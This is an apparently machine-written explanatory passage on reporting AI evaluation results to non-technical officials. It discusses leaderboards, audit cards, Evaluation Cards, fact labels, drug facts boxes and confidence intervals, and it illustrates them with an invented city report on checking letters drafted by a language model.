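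Many computer scientists also rely on other people's recommendations when choosing a language model. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers in Canada, five of them doctoral students, and seven relied mainly on such recommendations. They trusted their peers more than independent evaluators, and trusted the companies that sell the models least. One researcher admitted, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%".

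The paradox in the paper's title is that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. This is less striking given that five of them had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the researchers showed them examples during the interviews. Only three described using rankings to narrow down their options. There isn't much of a paradox in their case either, because someone can use a ranking with many small errors to cut 50 models to five, and if they then test those five, they don't need to trust the order.

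Advice from colleagues is useful because they do similar work and have often used the model themselves. But some participants waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it, and one had picked ChatGPT because it was the first to become popular in the lab. If everyone waits for others to go first, a model can stay popular without anyone checking whether a better one has come out.

### Rankings that users weight themselves

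All eight participants in Sadeghi and colleagues' study preferred leaderboards based on users' votes, such as Arena, to those based on fixed tests. Votes seem easier to interpret, since they come from people comparing answers to their own questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what the votes contain, using 135,634 comparisons between 53 models, collected by Arena from April to July 2025.

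About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI, which have little in common with letters about housing allowances. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Jung and colleagues also used two language models to check answers to mathematics questions. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time.

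Rankings also varied by subject. The correlation between a category's ranking and the overall ranking (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose which kinds of prompt count in a ranking of models and give some kinds extra weight. The ranking updates immediately, and users can open individual prompts to see what a category contains. Ten people with an average of 5.5 years' experience tried it in 45-minute sessions. Each chose one of ten models for a particular job, such as a customer-service chatbot.

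Participants used the tool thoughtfully. One found that a category that sounded relevant included subcategories unrelated to their work. Another disregarded a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it was based on too few votes. A third said that reading the prompts made them more confident in their choice. However, Jung and colleagues did not measure whether anyone chose a better model, and people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

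Custom weights would let Amsterdam's board and its chatbot users each see a ranking that reflected their own priorities. Someone could also adjust the weights until their favourite model came first. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or an incomplete understanding of the task. All ten participants in their study had developed or evaluated AI, so it can't show how well an official without that background would cope. Weights also can't make up for what voters didn't check, such as whether the deadline in a letter was correct.

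### What so few interviews can establish

The Amsterdam, Hardy, Sadeghi and Jung studies included interviews with 55 people in total. Interviews on this scale are good at uncovering common problems, and the interviewer can then ask what causes them. If one person in five has a certain difficulty, a random sample of 18 people has a 98% chance of including someone who has it, and a sample of eight has an 83% chance.

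Small samples give imprecise estimates of how common a problem is. If seven of eight randomly chosen researchers relied on their colleagues' advice, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. These samples were also not random. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one university's computer science department and through participants' contacts, and some interviewees already knew the lead researcher. Hardy and colleagues also relied partly on recommendations, and most of their interviewees were men. Few of them had decided against using benchmarks.

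Interviewees may also be wrong about their own behaviour. Those in Amsterdam predicted that raw scores would push them towards the top-scoring model, but nobody watched them choose one. But people in Amsterdam, the United States and Canada independently described the same trouble working out what a score meant for their work, so the problem is probably real and fairly widespread. The Amsterdam interviews are the most relevant to officials without technical training because they were designed to cover a wide range of expertise.

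### Evidence from everyday use

Schwartz and Waters doubt that clearer presentation can solve the problem, because dashboards and training may help people interpret a score but can't provide evidence of what happens when people use the system. For example, they point out that an "11% hallucination rate" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact) rarely comes with details of 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions.

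What an 11% error rate means depends heavily on what it is a percentage of. If 11% of letters contain a false statement, 11 residents in 100 will get a faulty letter. If 11% of individual statements are false, each letter makes ten statements, and errors are independent, about 69 letters in 100 will contain at least one false statement. The official would also want to know whether clerks notice and correct nearly all the errors, which would mainly take up their time, or whether the errors reach residents.

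To organise the evidence that decision-makers need, Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers:

- Abstract knowledge is what a model can do in principle. It comes from benchmarks and similar tests.
- Contextual knowledge is what happened in a particular setting. It comes from pilots, audits, user research and incident reports.
- Systematic knowledge is what happens across many organisations over time, including who benefits and who takes on new work or risks. It comes from long-term field studies and monitoring at many sites.

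Abstract, contextual and systematic knowledge about AI have been compared to laboratory results, medical case reports and epidemiology, respectively. When a city office uses an AI model to draft letters, the model's MMLU score is abstract knowledge. A trial in which one office's clerks spent ten minutes correcting each draft would provide contextual knowledge. Following 40 cities for a year would provide systematic knowledge, and could show whether that office was typical.

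Schwartz and Waters propose to gather this evidence through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Thousands of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, corrected or abandoned them. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks, so researchers could compare a model's performance under ideal conditions with what people got from it. FRAME would then publish indicators such as how much rework a system caused.

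FRAME is still a proposal. Schwartz and Waters leave the exact formulas for its indicators to later work, and nobody has yet shown that the indicators would lead to better decisions. Schwartz and Waters also have an interest in FRAME's success, because both belong to Civitaas Insights, which manages it, and partners pay for results tailored to their needs. They say that sponsors have no control over methods or publication, but they themselves still have an incentive to find existing tests inadequate. The interviews by Samson and Hardy and their colleagues independently support this criticism of existing tests.

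The plan also would not involve observing people at work. To protect confidential data, FRAME would use invented workplace scenarios, sometimes with specialist participants such as nurses or civil servants. A civil servant in a study may check a draft more carefully than one who has 60 letters to send that morning.

A more general objection is that field evidence is slow to collect and quickly goes out of date. Amsterdam's overview, published in 2026, included GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by the end of that year OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A year-long study of 40 cities could easily appear after the supplier had replaced the model. Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that such research is expensive. They hope that permanent panels and shared scenarios will allow regular testing, and that simulated users based on earlier participants will eventually automate some of it. But those simulated users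 would reproduce habits people formed with older models.

Some findings about people could remain useful after the model changes. Suppose a study of an older model found that clerks caught nine out of ten faulty drafts. If a quick trial shows that 12 of every 100 drafts from the new model are faulty, an official can estimate that about one in 100 letters will reach a resident with a mistake. The true number would be higher if clerks had become less careful because the new model made fewer mistakes.

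## Designing a report that informs trust

A report that informs trust has to make readers rely less on a bad system as well as more on a good one. Writers can check a draft by imagining that the system were much worse and seeing which sentences would have to change. "Civil servants found faults in 12 of 100 draft letters" would have to change, because a much worse system would produce more faulty letters. "We tested the model extensively" could stay as it is, so it gives readers no reason to trust a good model more than a bad one.

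### Starting from the decision

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues advise testers to work out which decision a result will inform before they design the test. Their advice draws on experience with cybersecurity evaluations, and they have not tested it experimentally. In their main example, someone has to decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the power plants or waterworks that employ them. Knowing this makes many possible tests unnecessary. Testers don't need to check whether the AI can teach programming, because the developers already know how to program, and a country without nuclear plants can skip tests that involve them.

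Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree in advance on the level of ability that would count as dangerous, so that nobody disputes it once the results are in. The city official could likewise set a limit of 10 faulty letters per 100 sent before seeing the results. If the official waited, a manager who already wanted the model could argue for a limit of 15.

### From model cards to Audit Cards

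The best-known format for describing an AI model is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (Yoo, Stroud and colleagues, 2025) lists its nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as demographic groups), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. A developer who fills them in honestly gives readers a good idea of what the model is for and where it performs badly. But no section is specifically about who ran the tests, who paid for them, or how much of the system the testers could examine.

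Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a format that includes this context. An audit card covers six things:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and what would make the findings out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, time, money and computing power they had;
- how they were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get mistakes corrected.

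Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout the report, including how much access they had to the model. Access matters most when a test finds nothing wrong. Readers should be less reassured if testers found no dangerous ability in two days than if they found none in two months.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, giving each item 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the auditors' selection and pay. Thirteen reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection and pay. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report would get full marks for outside review if it disclosed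 that there was none and justified the decision. Some later reports may do better.

### How Evaluation Cards trace a score

Audit cards depend on someone filling them in, and according to *Evaluation Cards*, few people have taken up such forms in the past. The paper describes a public website that instead collects results and documentation from existing databases. The researchers based the site's design on 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The paper gives the number of interviews as 10 in some places and 12 in others, but it lists 12 participants.

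Most leaderboards list a model, a benchmark and a score. *Evaluation Cards* attaches each score to a path with up to five levels. The paper's example is a claim about how well GPT-5 does on "MATH".

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection of benchmarks published together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
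| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

With such a path, the city official could find out whether a supplier's "88% on MMLU" covered all 57 subjects or only some. The path also helps explain why published scores disagree. Three organisations reported MATH-500 results for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, and a buyer who saw only one of them would not know the others existed.

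The website then adds four signals to help readers interpret a result.

| Signal | Question | What the website checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the test? | Whether the evaluator published a few basic settings | An exact repeat may need more settings |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the benchmark? | How many of 28 fields have an entry | A badly designed test can have complete documentation |
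| Provenance | Who reported the result? | Whether it came from the developer or an outsider, and what risks the benchmark carries | Evaluators describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Can readers compare the scores? | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between test set-ups or organisations | The threshold takes no account of chance |

For most tests, the basic settings are the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum answer length. Tests of AI agents also need a description of the plan and the limits the agent worked under.

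Researchers and policy readers can see the same information in different forms. The research view lists the missing settings by name and shows how the set-ups behind conflicting scores differed. The summary view, which opens by default, describes the same gap in a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. All the policy interviewees had mentioned the need for clear takeaways, because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details.

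Neither view includes a grade or a pass mark. The researchers want to show what is missing without enforcing a standard. They leave readers to decide whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and on local law. So the website can help the official judge whether to believe an 88% score, but not whether that score is high enough for letters.

### What the audit of published results found

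As of June 2026, the website covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The researchers grouped about 102,000 results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the settings on average and the developers gave none.

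Independent confirmation was also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. That party was usually an outsider. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. The researchers could compare different organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%). Confirmation was more common for popular benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where 41.4% of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations.

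Some of these gaps may come from how the website collects data. It takes many scores from leaderboards, so it could miss settings that the evaluator published elsewhere. Data collection seems especially likely to explain the low completeness scores. The median benchmark had entries in 3 of the 28 fields (10.7%), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from the program that extracts their documentation. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks the program had covered, and probably understates how well benchmark makers had documented their benchmarks.

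Matching names is another source of error. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, the website identified 77.4% correctly. If it treats one benchmark as two, a result that two parties reported can look like two unconfirmed results. Mistakes can also create false disagreements. As an example of conflicting scores, the paper cites Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

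The basic conclusion, that readers can rarely check a published score, would hold even with fairly large errors of this kind. But 96.5% of results get the same warning, so the warning rarely helps a buyer choose between two models. The other signals vary more and may help more. The researchers also worry that developers will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test.

### Simpler labels that users liked

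Yoo and colleagues designed a label for patients and showed it to 18 people in the United States who had received heart or primary care. The label had eight phone screens covering topics such as accuracy, warnings, limitations and regulatory status. One version described an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, and the other described a tool that predicts low blood pressure during surgery.

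Most participants liked the labels, and several said the accuracy figures or the regulator's clearance of the watch app increased their trust. Some of them did not consider the other information. One person praised the honesty of the limitations screen, and Yoo and colleagues conclude that admitting gaps can increase trust. Such honesty is worth encouraging, but it would be a problem if a list of serious faults reassured people about a product that deserved less trust.

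One participant considering a figure of 88% wanted to know "what happens to the other 12 percent". Several people asked about false alarms and missed cases, and the label made the two easy to confuse. Its summary gave the app's accuracy as 84%, but this was the share of the app's alerts that were correct. An app could reach that figure and still miss most cases of atrial fibrillation. Others wanted less information. One found the label "too much reading for a patient" and preferred to hear about the tool from a doctor.

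Another team borrowed the design of the European Union's energy labels, which grade household appliances with letters and colours. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, they showed 16 practitioners the labels of two programs that recognise objects in images. The first program had an overall grade of A and the second a C.

| | First program (A) | Second program (C) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
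| Accuracy on distorted images | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per image (watt-seconds) | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Running time (seconds) | 1.29 | 2.35 |

These figures, from the published version of *Bridging the Communication Gap*, show how much a single grade can leave out. The program that was wrong about 37% of the time got the A because it was faster and used less energy. It could be a sensible choice for sorting holiday photographs but a poor one for checking X-rays. Many interviewees could not tell how the overall grade was determined, and one asked about the colours, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Another thought "robustness", the label's term for accuracy on distorted images, meant the program rarely hallucinated.

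The interviewees still found the labels helpful for comparing models and explaining them to customers. One said the label made it possible to decide immediately, which helps only if the decision is right. The interviewees had answered a public call about AI labels, so they were probably more interested in the idea than most people, and only one described themselves as a beginner. Several wanted to set their own weights for the overall grade or to have a second page explaining the measures. Either change would keep the first page simple without losing the details.

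A report can safely leave out a detail if knowing it would not change the reader's decision. By that test, the energy-style label leaves out too much for readers who need accuracy, and the first page of the patient label leaves out too much for those worried about missed cases. Amsterdam's 1-to-5 ratings have a similar weakness, but they rate factuality, honesty and cost separately, so readers can still see the trade-offs.

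### What trials of drug facts boxes add

Researchers have tested a similar format for medicines, the drug facts box, more thoroughly. This one-page table compares outcomes for people who did and did not take a drug. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, which doctors add to an antidepressant that has not worked well enough. A magazine advertisement for Abilify gave no figures for its benefit. The box shows that patients on Abilify improved by 3 points more on a 60-point scale than patients on a placebo, and that an additional 21% had severe restlessness.

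In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with a box of figures about the drug chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. Schwartz and Woloshin invented the box and founded a company in the field, so they had an interest in the result, but the difference is very large. Because the ordinary advertisements contained much less information, the trial shows that giving people the figures helps, but not that a table is better than a paragraph with the same figures.

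In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about flu vaccines or antibiotics for ear infections, either as a table or as text. People who saw the table answered 79.6% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for those who read the text. The format had almost no effect on trust or on whether people would recommend the treatment. Both treatments had benefits and harms and there was no right choice, so this result does not show that the table failed to improve decisions.

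A box can also lower trust, as it should when a product is poor. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a later review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for the drug aducanumab. According to the review, the box shows no meaningful difference between the drug and a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, alongside figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

A short explanation can help when a test measures only a stand-in for what people want. In a trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin offered a choice between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that only lowered cholesterol. Of the people who read a brief explanation of the difference, 71% picked the first drug, which was the better choice, compared with 59% of those who didn't. MMLU is a roughly similar stand-in for how well a model writes the official's letters, so a sentence such as "This test did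 not involve writing letters" might have a similar effect.

The evidence on how to write the numbers is less clear. A count seems to have helped Lai and Tan's participants make sense of a percentage, but Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. Perhaps a report mainly needs to make clear what the percentage refers to, which the rows and columns of a drug facts box already do. "Out of 100" can also mislead. Among the 1,519 people who left comments in Brick and colleagues' study, 7.9% thought the phrase meant that the researchers had studied only 100 people (or 1,000, depending on the topic), and many of them complained that this was too few. A report should therefore state the error rate and the size of the test separately.

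The evidence for the medical formats is also limited. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* describes a guideline on health information that contains no clear recommendation on fact boxes, because only two small randomised trials of them met its criteria.

| Format | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Opinions | Mostly positive; systematic usability tests still planned |
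| Patient fact labels | Opinions | Mostly positive, though some patients preferred to ask a doctor |
| Energy-style AI labels | Opinions | Mostly positive, with confusion about grades and measures |
| Accuracy figures for AI systems (Erlei and colleagues) | Choices | People picked better systems |
| Drug facts boxes | Choices | More people picked the better drug |
| Tables instead of text (Brick and colleagues) | Comprehension and choices | Better comprehension, similar choices |

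Of these AI formats, only the simplest, an accuracy figure, has improved people's decisions in an experiment. The more elaborate documents may do better, but so far the evidence shows only that people like them.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

A model that writes 88 sound letters in a test of 100 might write 84 or 91 in another test of 100 letters of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range that accounts for this chance variation. If testers calculated such an interval for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

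The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. It fails badly when n is small and p is near 0 or 1. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 20 questions had proved it perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Right answers | 95% Wilson interval |
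|---|---:|
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 44 of 50 | 76% to 94% |
| 88 of 100 | 80% to 93% |
| 880 of 1,000 | 86% to 90% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse in smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on tests with right-or-wrong answers. With 15 questions, a standard t interval contained the true value 72% of the time, and the Wilson interval did so 96% of the time. On data from real evaluations, the figures were 86% and 96%.

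The interval is valid only if each question is a separate piece of evidence. If a city tests ten slightly different versions of each of ten enquiries, the 100 drafts provide less evidence than drafts for 100 unrelated enquiries would, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

The interval also covers only the chance variation from which questions were included in the test. MMLU has so many questions that a score of 88% has an interval of only about half a point either way, but that precision applies to answering multiple-choice questions, not to writing letters.

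### Rewriting "88% accurate"

Suppose a city tests a model on 100 enquiries about housing allowances. Civil servants answer the same enquiries without the model, and another group checks and corrects the model's drafts. Before the test, the city decides to approve a way of working only if the entire uncertainty interval for the rate of faulty letters sent to residents is below 10 in 100. The details are invented, but a real report could look like this.

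| Line | Report |
|---|---|
| Errors | 12 in every 100 drafts had a fault that someone needed to correct. The true rate is probably between 7 and 20. |
| Task | Letters to residents about housing allowances. We tested 60 routine letters (3 faulty) and 40 about a change in circumstances (9 faulty). |
| Present method | Civil servants working without the model wrote 9 faulty letters in 100 (probable range 5 to 16). |
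| Worst errors | Two drafts gave a deadline that was too late. A resident who relied on one could have lost a payment. |
| After checking | When civil servants checked every draft, 3 letters in 100 were still faulty (probable range 1 to 8). |
| Tester | Two members of the city's complaints team, who did not know how each letter had been written. The supplier did not pay for the test or see the enquiries beforehand. |
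| Version and date | Model X, version 3.1, with the city's own instructions, November 2026. Repeat the test if the model or the instructions change. |
| Decision | The result supports using the model for drafts if a civil servant checks every one. It does not support sending unchecked letters, even routine ones. |

The errors line gives the number of faulty letters instead of a percentage of unspecified answers. It also makes good models easier to tell apart, because 12 faults and 6 faults look further apart than 88% and 94%. Readers should still get the counts, since a supplier could truthfully describe a fall from 2 faults in 100 to 1 as "half the errors". Schwartz and Woloshin criticise an advertisement for the drug Lipitor for this reason, which described a cut in the risk of stroke from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years as "nearly half".

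The task line corrects the assumption that a score applies to every kind of work. It also lets another office adjust the result for its own mix of letters. If only a fifth of that office's letters are routine, it should expect about 19 faulty drafts in 100.

The line on the current method gives the human baseline that many of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees wanted. The model did slightly worse than the civil servants in this test, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

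An average counts a clumsy sentence and a wrong deadline equally, so the report needs a separate line for the worst errors. With that line, the clerks who check the drafts also know to look at the deadline first.

The line about checking shows what residents would receive. The official is deciding whether to introduce a new way of working that includes the clerks' checks as well as the model. A test of unchecked drafts would have shown how often the model makes mistakes but not how often clerks miss them.

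The tester line contains the most important parts of an audit card. It gives readers a reason to believe the figures and more detail than a certification label would. The version and date help keep readers from trusting a new model because of an old result.

Many busy officials will read only the last line, which turns the figures into a decision, so it has to include the condition that someone checks every draft. This applies even to routine letters. Only 5% of those drafts were faulty, which is below the city's limit, but with 60 letters the interval runs from 2 to 14 in 100, so the true rate could be above the limit. If the city tested 200 routine letters and found 10 faulty, the interval would be 3 to 9 in 100, and the result would support sending such letters unchecked.

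Each marker for such a report has to assess 300 letters, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Cities that send similar letters could share the work, and a published benchmark can help them choose which few models to test.

### Testing a report on its readers

The rewritten version looks more informative than "88% accurate", but people misunderstood many labels that also looked informative. To find out whether it works, researchers would have to test it on readers as carefully as the city tested the model.

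Brick and colleagues' study is a good starting point for testing a report. They ran a pilot, chose their main analyses in advance, and asked people factual questions with the information still in front of them. A similar test here might ask how many letters in 100 would be faulty after checking, or whether the result applies to letters about parking fines. The answers would reveal misunderstandings, but not whether the report helps people make better decisions.

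Researchers could test how the report affects the decision to adopt a model by using two models that both score 88% on MMLU. One would produce 12 faulty drafts in 100. The other would produce 40, enough to leave too many faulty letters even after checking. Researchers would randomly assign each official one of the models and either its MMLU score or its full report. The official would then decide whether the city should use that model with checks. Officials who see only the score can't tell the models apart, so those who read the full report should approve the first model more often than they do, and the second less often. If approval rose equally for both models, the report would have made officials more willing to adopt a model without helping them judge which one to adopt.

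The next step is to see how clerks treat individual drafts after reading a report. Suppose each group handles drafts from the better model, and two versions of the report produce these results.

| What clerks read | Sound drafts accepted (of 88) | Faulty drafts accepted (of 12) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "88% accurate" | 66 | 9 |
| First version of the report | 79 | 11 |
| Second version of the report | 79 | 4 |

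Researchers who counted only the sound drafts would consider the two versions equally good. The first made clerks accept almost everything, so more faulty letters reached residents. The second helped clerks recognise the faults, perhaps because it told them to check deadlines. A questionnaire about trust might not reveal this difference. For yes-or-no advice, researchers could also have clerks answer before seeing the advice, then use Schemmer and colleagues' measures of how often people switch to right advice and resist wrong advice.

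The test needs many decisions about faulty drafts to give a reliable result. It would be better to get them by recruiting more clerks than by raising the share of faulty drafts. If half the drafts were faulty, clerks might notice that the model was doing much worse than reported and stop believing the report. If 100 clerks in each group handled 25 drafts each, 3 of them faulty, every group would make 300 decisions about faulty drafts while seeing the reported error rate.

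Researchers should also check whether the report makes people trust the model too little. A vivid description of a missed deadline could frighten officials into rejecting a model that would have reduced mistakes, or lead clerks to rewrite dozens of sound drafts. The report would then need to put the error in proportion, for instance by including how often civil servants get deadlines wrong without the model.
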